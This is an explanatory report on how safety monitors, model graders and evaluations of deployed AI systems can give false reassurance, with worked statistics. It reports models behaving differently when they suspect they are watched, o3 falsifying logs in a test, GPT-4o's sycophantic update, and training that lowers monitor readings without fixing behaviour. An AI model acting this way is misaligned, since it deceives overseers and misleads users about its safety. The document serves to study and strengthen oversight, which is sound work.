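Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar saw the same tendency in ten older models. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged across 32 values, the increase ranged from 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

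When a model recognises a test, the direction of the error in its score may depend on what it takes the test to be measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on prompts from a safety dataset. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. An operator who knows only that a model recognised a test therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

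In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states produced these scores. But Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

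Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, and used activation probes to look for unwritten awareness. OpenAI describes a related problem in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), where metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

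### Repeating each prompt

Benchmarks often run each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, measured what such tests miss by having four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) answer each of 90 prompts three times, then 100 times. The prompts came from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. A model grader labelled the answers. Both rounds used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's choice of words least random.

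With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 answers, every model failed at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many more risk categories. Some of this increase comes simply from making more attempts. If a prompt has a 1% chance of failure per attempt, the chance of no failures is 97% over three attempts but only 37% over 100.

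The comparison between models also depended heavily on what Broadwater counted as a failure. These are the rates for two of the models, per 100,000 answers to the test prompts:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these, plus gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

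GPT-OSS-20B looks better by every definition, but an operator who changed the definition between versions could easily mistake the effect of that change for a decline in the model. The model's failure rate also varied with temperature, from about 8% at 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so an operator should test at the setting that customers use.

Running each prompt several times helps much more with comparing versions than with estimating the failure rate for prompts in general. Suppose one prompt in ten fails half the time and the rest never fail, so the true average is 5%. If an operator picks 90 prompts at random and runs each three times, chance typically moves the estimate by about 1.9 percentage points. Running each 100 times reduces this only to 1.6, because the operator may still have picked too many or too few of the prompts that fail. Running 9,000 different prompts once each would reduce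 it to 0.2.

When the company reruns the same 90 prompts on a new version, the choice of prompts affects both scores in much the same way, and most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the answers. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from three to 100 then cuts the typical error in each score from about 1 point to 0.2. Broadwater found that estimates generally settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Collecting and grading 50 answers to each of the 90 prompts would use about 8 million tokens, at roughly 1,800 tokens per graded answer.

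### Testing whole conversations

Testing a model's answers to an opening message, even a hundred times, does not measure how it replies later in the conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. In a passage that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

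Business Standard describes Anthropic's approach, in which a second model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. In one example, the user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate.

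This scoring rule makes the result depend on the conversation's length. In Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. If a model succeeded at that rate on each of ten messages, and its replies were independent, it would complete only 87% of conversations without a failure. Real replies aren't independent, and Salmani and Lewis found that safety fell as conversations continued, so the actual figure could be higher or lower. Cisco, which sells AI security products, has also found that some models score well on single messages but fail much more often under repeated attempts.

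A simulated user makes the test more realistic but harder to repeat exactly. If the company replaces the model that plays the user, the pressure on the coding agent may change even though the agent hasn't. When comparing versions of the agent, the company should keep the same simulator and conversation length, and run each scenario several times. If it changes the simulator, it should also rerun the old version of the agent with the new simulator.

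### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

When a test is rerun, the score can also fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with the property the test is meant to measure. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

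The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that these results didn't show a loss of ability. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code. The test ran the marks along with the code, so a correct program could fail. The other test used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor also tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was reliably checking the numbers, and the score fell from almost perfect to almost zero because the usual answer had changed.

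The behaviour had still changed, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes can break products that rely on a model. Chen and colleagues later improved their test by adding composite numbers and still found a decline in accuracy, from 84% to 51%, though it was much smaller than the original one. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

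Safety tests can have the same faults. If a test set contains only harmful requests, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every time, just as it can in a test of recognising primes that contains only primes by always answering "prime". Anthropic similarly criticises refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail people who need help. The coding company should therefore mix forbidden actions with permitted ones that look similar. If an update makes the agent refuse both more often, the company will see that the agent has become more cautious in general rather than better at recognising its limits.

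Google recently ran into a modern version of the formatting problem, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*. In a test with 11 prompts, a model grader failed three runs that had met the criterion because it read only the agent's final message. An agent might check a command's syntax before running it without telling the user, so an update that made its messages shorter could lower its score even if it checked just as often. Google concluded that graders should read the record of the agent's actions. In another case, an agent searched without following its instructions because a fault in the surrounding software, not the model, delivered them one turn too late.

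### Keeping a test set useful

An operator has to replace some test items regularly. According to Business Standard's report on Anthropic's recommendations, a model may recognise items that were in its training data and score well without being safer. OpenAI also cautions that older conversations may no longer produce the same failures as current traffic, because people change how they use AI.

The operator should also run new items on the old version, or it can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. Suppose the coding agent's old version scored 95% on last year's items and the new version scores 90% on this year's. If the old version scores 88% on this year's items, the new version is two points better on them, despite the apparent five-point decline.

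A set of items hidden from the developers can serve as the second measurement. If an update raises the score on the familiar set from 90% to 97% but leaves the hidden set at 90%, the developers have probably fitted the model to the familiar items. A company that tests a vendor's model should check whether the vendor retains its prompts, because the items stop being hidden if they enter the vendor's training data. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists limiting what models learn about evaluations in training as a way to reduce their awareness of being evaluated.

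To check how realistic a test set is, the operator can mix its transcripts with production transcripts and ask a model to tell them apart. A 2025 study, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The models often relied on formatting or artificial web pages, which an operator can remove. They also labelled too many transcripts as tests, so the operator needs to include production transcripts to count the false alarms.

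A test may become less convincing over time because newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and invented data. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic now builds some of its scenarios from real internal transcripts. Replaying conversations may also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models took replayed conversations for evaluations about as rarely as they did production conversations.

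Even then, the operator should measure the gap between the test and production directly, as OpenAI has started to do. The coding company could collect real decisions in which the agent met a restriction, have its readers judge them by the same rules as the test, and compare the success rates. With 200 independent decisions in each setting and success rates of about 50% and 70%, the margin of error on the gap would be around nine percentage points. Reducing it to three would take about 2,000 decisions in each setting. The company would have to repeat this for new versions, because the gaps that Hsu and Arnesen found differed by as much as 27 points between models, which is far too much to safely apply one version's correction to the next.

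## How a proxy can keep reading safe while safety declines

A proxy gives false reassurance when it still indicates safety after the safety property has declined past its limit. For example, the coding company's alerts can stay steady even after its agent's violation rate has passed 20. The company then has to look for evidence outside its alert dashboard, and where it should look depends on what has gone wrong.

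### A route of wear the proxy cannot see

A proxy can work as designed and still miss a decline with a different cause, as when the company's proxy tracked careless edits but not misuse of credentials. OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT had a similar gap in early 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations, so a rise in distress would not have affected their counts. An early warning came in March, when people emailed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders about incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them as no person ever had.

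Reports that fit none of the operator's categories often point to this kind of gap. One such report means little, but several similar ones are worth investigating. Monitoring of agents can have the same gap. For the long-running model it paused, OpenAI found that checks on single actions missed problems that were visible across whole sequences of actions.

To find such failures, an operator has to examine real sessions without a fixed list of things to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose unknown failures from users' responses. This method uses information that operators already have, but it works best when users notice the problem and react. A user who enjoys being flattered may not object, and a customer may never learn that the coding agent used a colleague's credentials. The company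 should therefore also have people read some random sessions together with their tool logs and note anything that seems wrong.

### An instrument that wears with the model

Updates to a model can make a probe stale, as well as other classifiers that depend on the model's internal numbers. A study from March 2026 suggests that operators can't reliably detect this by watching for a drop in the classifier's confidence.

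Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained logistic classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, using 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic. They then left the classifiers unchanged and added noise to the test embeddings to imitate what a model update might do. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of the errors.

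Confidence stayed high because a logistic classifier can be just as confident after noise reverses its answer. It gives each comment a score, calls the comment toxic if the score is above zero, and is more confident the further the score is from zero. A score of 2 means 88% confidence that a comment is toxic. If noise lowers the score by 4, the result is −2, and the classifier is 88% confident that the same comment is harmless.

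The drift in this experiment was added noise, not the effect of a real update, and it was larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues say the noise that caused the collapse turned an embedding by about one degree, but by their formula for random noise, it was about 0.6 times as long as the embedding and would turn it by about 30 degrees. A real update might move embeddings less, or in a more orderly way that leaves toxic and harmless comments separate. Probes usually suffered much less damage than this in Duan's fine-tuned models. Operators therefore can't learn from this experiment how often updates break classifiers or how large an update has to be to do so, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in real updates as unknown. Their result about confidence is more useful because it follows from how the classifier calculates its scores.

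An operator could still use the confidence readings to detect that something had changed, because a sudden fall of 0.12 across 2,000 test comments on the day of an update is far more than chance would produce. But a 14% fall in confidence doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen by a similarly small amount. To measure the change in accuracy, the operator has to run labelled examples through the updated model and score them with the old classifier.

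A fixed test can also become less useful when models score too high for it to show small changes in safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this happened with the company's standard test of disallowed content, on which recent models scored almost perfectly. A harder set, built to resemble production conversations, showed statistically significant declines in two categories between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, the faster of the main GPT-5 models. OpenAI's reviewers judged the violations in one of these categories to be low in severity. Scores bunched near 100% are a sign of this problem, and an operator can check for it by testing a model whose safety has been deliberately weakened. If that model also scores near 100%, the test is too easy to detect a decline in safety.

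### Reviewing only what the monitor flags

Many operators have people review the cases that a monitor flags. This shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many violations the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 conversations a month, and its sensitivity falls while violations become more common:

| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 600 |
| Sensitivity of the monitor | 60% | 20% |
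| Conversations flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 120 | 120 |
| Violations missed | 80 | 480 |
| Violations expected in 2,000 random unflagged conversations | about 2 | about 10 |

Violations have tripled, but the dashboard shows the same numbers. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would confirm 80% of the flags in both months. The exact match is contrived, but a rough match would also hide the increase. Chance typically moves a count of 150 by about 12, so the company would probably ignore a month with 140 or 160 flags. The rise in violations and the drop in the monitor's performance could also have the same cause, since longer sessions can both raise the violation rate and weaken the monitor.

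A random check of unflagged conversations would expose the change. If the company reads 2,000 of them and investigates whenever it finds six or more violations, it will raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time at the launch rate and detect the later rate about 92% of the time. The check would give only a rough estimate of how many violations were missed, since finding 10 in the sample would be consistent with anywhere from about 240 to 920 in the month. For the same purpose, OpenAI has a model review a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through, although the reviewing model can make mistakes.

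Between such checks, the company can see whether the monitor flagged violations it learned about in other ways, such as through customer complaints or security incidents. If the monitor flagged six of the first ten violations that customers reported but only two of the latest ten, it has probably become less sensitive. This evidence is weak because there are so few cases and customers report only what they notice, but the company can collect it with almost no effort.

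When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how often models try to cheat in its tests, it treats its monitor's counts as lower bounds. It estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cheating attempts that people had identified. An operator can test its own monitor the same way, but if people found the known cases because they were obvious, the monitor will seem more sensitive than it is.

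### Averages that hide a failing group

An average can stay below its limit while a small group of users faces a much higher rate. Suppose an update lowers the coding agent's rate from 12 to 8 per 100,000 turns for most customers, but raises it to 300 for those who use the agent to manage databases. If these customers account for 2% of turns, the overall rate is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 300, or about 14. The company would still be within its limit of 20, even though the database customers face 25 times the launch rate. To protect each group, the company also needs to set a limit for each one.

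Harm to a small group of vulnerable people is even harder to see in an average. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. A trial with 10,000 random users would include about seven of them. If an update harmed all seven and slightly pleased everyone else, average satisfaction would rise.

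Anthropic had trouble detecting this kind of uneven decline in 2025, though in the quality of Claude's answers rather than their safety. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some responses worse between August and early September. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

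Some users had a far worse experience than average, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. An error rate of 0.8% could mean that every user gets one bad response in 125 or that one user in 125 gets only bad responses, and the actual pattern was somewhere in between.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The complaints seemed contradictory because some people were having serious trouble while others saw nothing wrong. Such contradictions are a useful sign that a decline is affecting a hidden group of users, because a decline that affected everyone equally would produce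 more consistent reports. In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Another quality problem of this kind occurred in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes that affected different parts of its traffic at different times. One change contained a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude then kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Another change, an instruction to write less, caused no decline in the evaluations Anthropic ran before release. When engineers later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

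The company with the coding agent can look for hidden groups by splitting its direct test results by task, session length, language, software version and type of customer. In a random sample of 100,000 turns, the database customers would contribute about 2,000 turns and six violations, compared with the 0.24 expected at the launch rate. But if the company divides its customers into 50 groups of that size, chance alone will probably give at least one group two or more violations. The company should confirm a surprising result in any group with a new sample from that group.

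### A grader that shares the model's blind spots

A model grader may miss a violation because it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading. Suppose the coding agent treats any password in a customer's files as one it may use, and the grader does too. At launch, the agent takes 12 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns, including 2 with passwords it found. After an update it takes 26, including 16 with found passwords. If the grader catches every other kind of violation, it will count 10 both times.

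Correcting for the grader's errors wouldn't help if the company used its original calibration. The grader caught 10 of 12 violations at launch, so its sensitivity was 83%. Dividing the new count of 10 by 0.83 gives an estimate of 12 violations, the same number as at launch.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this problem when language models judged one another's answers to questions with known solutions. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked some correct answers wrong.

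A more capable grader makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the mistakes of the model it grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their capabilities improved, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The two papers don't show how often graders miss safety violations for this reason, but using a grader from the same family as the deployed model seems risky.

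The company might notice the problem if a grader from another developer starts to disagree with the usual one about a particular kind of session. To confirm it, people need to label some of the outputs that the usual grader passed. They should form their own view before they see the grader's explanation, because a fluent argument for allowing use of the found password might persuade them as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each combination of model and grader separately.

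### Training or selecting on the proxy

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy for a monitored model's safety may become a target when developers use it in training or to choose which version to release.

Selection alone can make a proxy too optimistic, even if no model learns anything about it. Suppose a company builds ten candidate updates whose true violation rates average 15 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3. The company estimates each rate from alerts, which adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 3. If both follow normal distributions, the lowest estimate will average about 8.5, but the true rate of that candidate will average about 11.7. Picking the lowest estimate tends to find a safer model, but not one as safe as the estimate suggests. With 100 candidates, the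 lowest estimate averages 4.4 and the corresponding true rate 9.7, so the error grows as the company compares more candidates.

Training on the proxy is riskier than selecting on it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that training a model on a monitor's signal can make that signal a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. These studies include *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) and *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026).

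An operator should be suspicious when the optimised measure improves much more than the others. If alerts fall by half after an update but customer complaints and security incidents stay the same, the update may have reduced alerts more than violations. A direct test that had no role in training or selection would show whether violations fell as much as alerts did.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

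In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had used signs of user approval both to train the model and to select it. OpenAI's account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in unusual detail the evidence the company had before the release.

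The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had produced many versions of the update and kept a few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups respond to different versions. Users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Results from OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, also generally looked good.

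Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how clearly they identified the reason. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that could have tested the model for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update.

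OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The March version that OpenAI had just restored wasn't a safe baseline either. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. A company that compares each update only with the one before can miss a decline spread over several releases, so it also needs to compare new versions with a fixed standard or with an older version that it has tested directly.

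OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and undesirable personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good. This seems sensible, because OpenAI's A/B tests measured whether people liked the model and so couldn't rule out a problem that people might like.

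A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives another reason to doubt that usage figures measure wellbeing. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who were already struggling may have used it more. But an operator who took frequent visits as a sign of a healthy product would still have misread these users.

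For GPT-5, OpenAI went further and trained on a sycophancy score, which made that score a target too. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of real responses was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The similar results suggest that training improved the model's behaviour in use. The evidence would be weaker if the same grader supplied the training reward and judged the real responses, because the model could have learned to satisfy that grader in both settings.

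### Using several proxies at once

An operator who watches several proxies can catch a decline that one of them misses, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If three proxies each have a 40% chance of missing a decline, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%, when their misses are independent, but still 40% when the same thing causes all three to fail.

Graders from different developers turn out to be far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

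equivalent number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For ten judges, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. If new judges were equally correlated, a panel of 100 would be equivalent to only 4.6 independent judges, and no panel could exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models they evaluated, including models from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

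Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence in a panel of nine frontier models from seven families. The panel provided about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel in every condition. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The panel was judging whether one statement follows from another, so the figures may not carry over to safety grading. Even so, they give operators little reason to count nine matching verdicts as nine separate pieces of evidence.

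Changing the type of grader may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, and found that the two types' errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The comparison included only two decision models, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

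Proxies that measure different things are more promising, but they can still fail for the same reason. A change to the model's weights can affect both an activation probe and the written reasoning that a second monitor checks. Customer complaints don't depend on the model's internal states, so they may reveal a problem that both monitors miss, if customers can see it. In the GPT-4o release, flattery could plausibly have raised thumbs-up ratings, user preferences and return visits together. In that case, good results on all three would be little better evidence of safety than a good result on one.

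The company can test its proxies for shared failures by staging 20 kinds of wear and recording which proxies miss each one. If three proxies each miss eight of the 20 independently, there should be only about one kind that all three miss. If all three miss the same six, the company's coverage has a serious gap that a fourth proxy using the same signals probably won't close. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes before relying on their vote.

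## Combining a cheap proxy with a small number of direct tests

Trusted human labels can also correct a proxy's reading. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) combines many automatic verdicts with a few human ones. The operator compares the two on the same traces to estimate how far the grader's rate is from the true rate, and adjusts the rate for all the traffic by that amount.

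### Correcting the grader's rate

The method has four steps:

1. The grader scores all N conversations from the period, giving 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average of these verdicts is the grader's rate.
2. The operator draws n of those conversations at random, and people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. For each labelled conversation, the operator subtracts the grader's verdict from the human label. The difference is 1 if the grader missed a violation, −1 if it raised a false alarm and 0 if they agree.
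4. The operator adds the average difference to the grader's rate.

In symbols, with Y for the human label and F for the grader's verdict:

estimate = average of F over all N + average of (Y − F) over the n labelled

variance ≈ variance of (Y − F) / n + variance of F / N

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Suppose a grader flags 0.8% of 100,000 conversations, and people label a random sample of 2,000. Both the people and the grader flag 14 of these as violations, only the people flag another 10, and only the grader flags another 2. The human rate in the sample is therefore higher than the grader's by (10 − 2) / 2,000, or 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate for all the conversations is 0.8% + 0.4% = 1.2%.

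| Evidence used | Estimated rate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader only, 100,000 conversations | 0.8% | ±0.06 |
| Human labels only, 2,000 conversations | 1.2% | ±0.48 |
| Both | 1.2% | ±0.34 |

The grader's own estimate has a narrow margin of error, but it is wrong. Combining it with the 2,000 human labels gives a margin of error that would take about 3,900 labels without the grader. This is because the grader and the person disagree on only 12 of the 2,000 conversations, so the difference between the person's label and the grader's (Y − F) has about half the variance of the person's label alone (Y).

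The labels alone also gave 1.2% because the sample happened to contain the same share of flagged conversations as the full traffic. With worse luck, the sample might have contained 20 flagged conversations instead of 16, and people might have confirmed 17 of those 20. With the same 10 missed violations, the labels alone would then give 27 / 2,000, or 1.35%, while the combined estimate would be 0.8% + (10 − 3) / 2,000, or 1.15%. The company knows the flag rate across all 100,000 conversations, so it can correct for much of the chance variation in the sample.

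The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is. On average, the grader's rate in the sample equals its rate in the traffic, so the two cancel, leaving the true rate. If a grader flagged every conversation, the initial estimate would be 100%, and the correction would reduce it to the violation rate in the labeled sample. The sensitivity and specificity correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also gives 1.2% in the main example, but it fails if the grader can't tell violations from harmless outputs.

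This guarantee depends on how the operator collects the labels. If people had labelled only flagged conversations, they would have confirmed 14 out of every 16, and the company would have wrongly lowered its rate to 0.7%. If readers miss a fifth of violations, the estimate will be a fifth too low, and the margin of error won't account for this. The guarantee also fails if the operator tunes the grader on the same labels, because the grader would then make fewer mistakes in the sample than in the rest of the traffic.

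*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledged the connection in their original paper. The connection is useful because survey statisticians have spent decades working out which people to interview when interviews are expensive, and an operator has much the same problem when deciding what to label.

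Mozer also describes an error that could easily affect comparisons between model versions. Say the grader flags 0.8% of conversations with both versions, but the true rates are 1.2% for the old version and 1.6% for the new one. If the company pools its labels and applies one average correction to both versions, the correction cancels out when the company subtracts one rate from the other, and the versions look equally safe. Adding more labels to the pool won't help, because the bias comes from the difference between versions in how much the grader misses. The company needs a separate labelled sample for each version.

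### How much a grader can save

The number of human labels the grader saves depends on the correlation, r, between its verdicts and the human labels. If the company has far more graded conversations than labelled ones and weights the grader's verdicts optimally, n labels combined with the grader give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) labels alone.

| Correlation | Value of 2,000 labels |
|---|---|
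| 0.3 | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | about 2,700 |
| 0.7 | about 3,900 |
| 0.9 | about 10,500 |

The correlation in the worked example is 0.71. A grader has to be very good before it can replace most of the labelling, and grading more conversations can't make up for a weak grader.

A weak grader can make the basic estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. If the grader in the example still caught 14 of the 24 violations but raised 26 false alarms instead of 2, the corrected rate would still be 1.2%. Its margin of error would be ±0.59 percentage points, compared with ±0.48 from the labels alone.

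Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y over the n labelled + λ × (average of F over all N − average of F over the n labelled)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves the grader out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. When N is large, the best λ is the covariance of Y and F divided by the variance of F. For the grader with 26 false alarms, the best λ is about 0.34, which reduces the margin to ±0.43, slightly better than with the labels alone. For the original grader, it is about 0.87, which barely changes the result.

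*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that *PPI++* intervals always improve on those from labels alone only when the labelled sample is large, although *PPI++* describes the improvement as universal. The operator has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and errors in λ add noise. For normally distributed data, the grader helps only if its correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.02 with 2,000, so it is a problem mainly for very small samples. But safety labels are mostly zeros, and a sample of 2,000 with only three violations provides little information about the correlation.

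Small samples can also produce intervals that are too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein data with a good predictor, whose correlation with the true values was 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight λ for the other largely fixed this. An operator could also set λ from the previous month's labels.

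### Choosing which conversations to label

Most of the 2,000 randomly chosen conversations are harmless and look harmless, so reading them provides little information. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, labels a larger share of some groups than others, and weights each group's results by its share of all traffic. The grader's score is a natural way to form the groups.

In the worked example, the grader missed about 500 violations among its 99,200 unflagged conversations. If the grader gives scores instead of just verdicts, most of those 500 may have scored only slightly below its threshold. The company could then divide its 2,000 labels like this:

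| Group | Conversations | Violations (unknown to the company) | Labels | Conversations each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 700 | 100 | 8 |
| Borderline | 5,000 | 400 | 600 | about 8 |
| Low score | 94,200 | 100 | 1,300 | about 72 |

If readers find 88, 48 and 1 violations in the three groups, the estimated total is 704 + 400 + 72 = 1,176, a rate of about 1.18%. Without the weights, the company would divide 137 violations by 2,000 labels and report 6.9%. With the group rates in the table, the margin of error is about ±0.21 points. Matching that with random sampling would take more than 10,000 labels.

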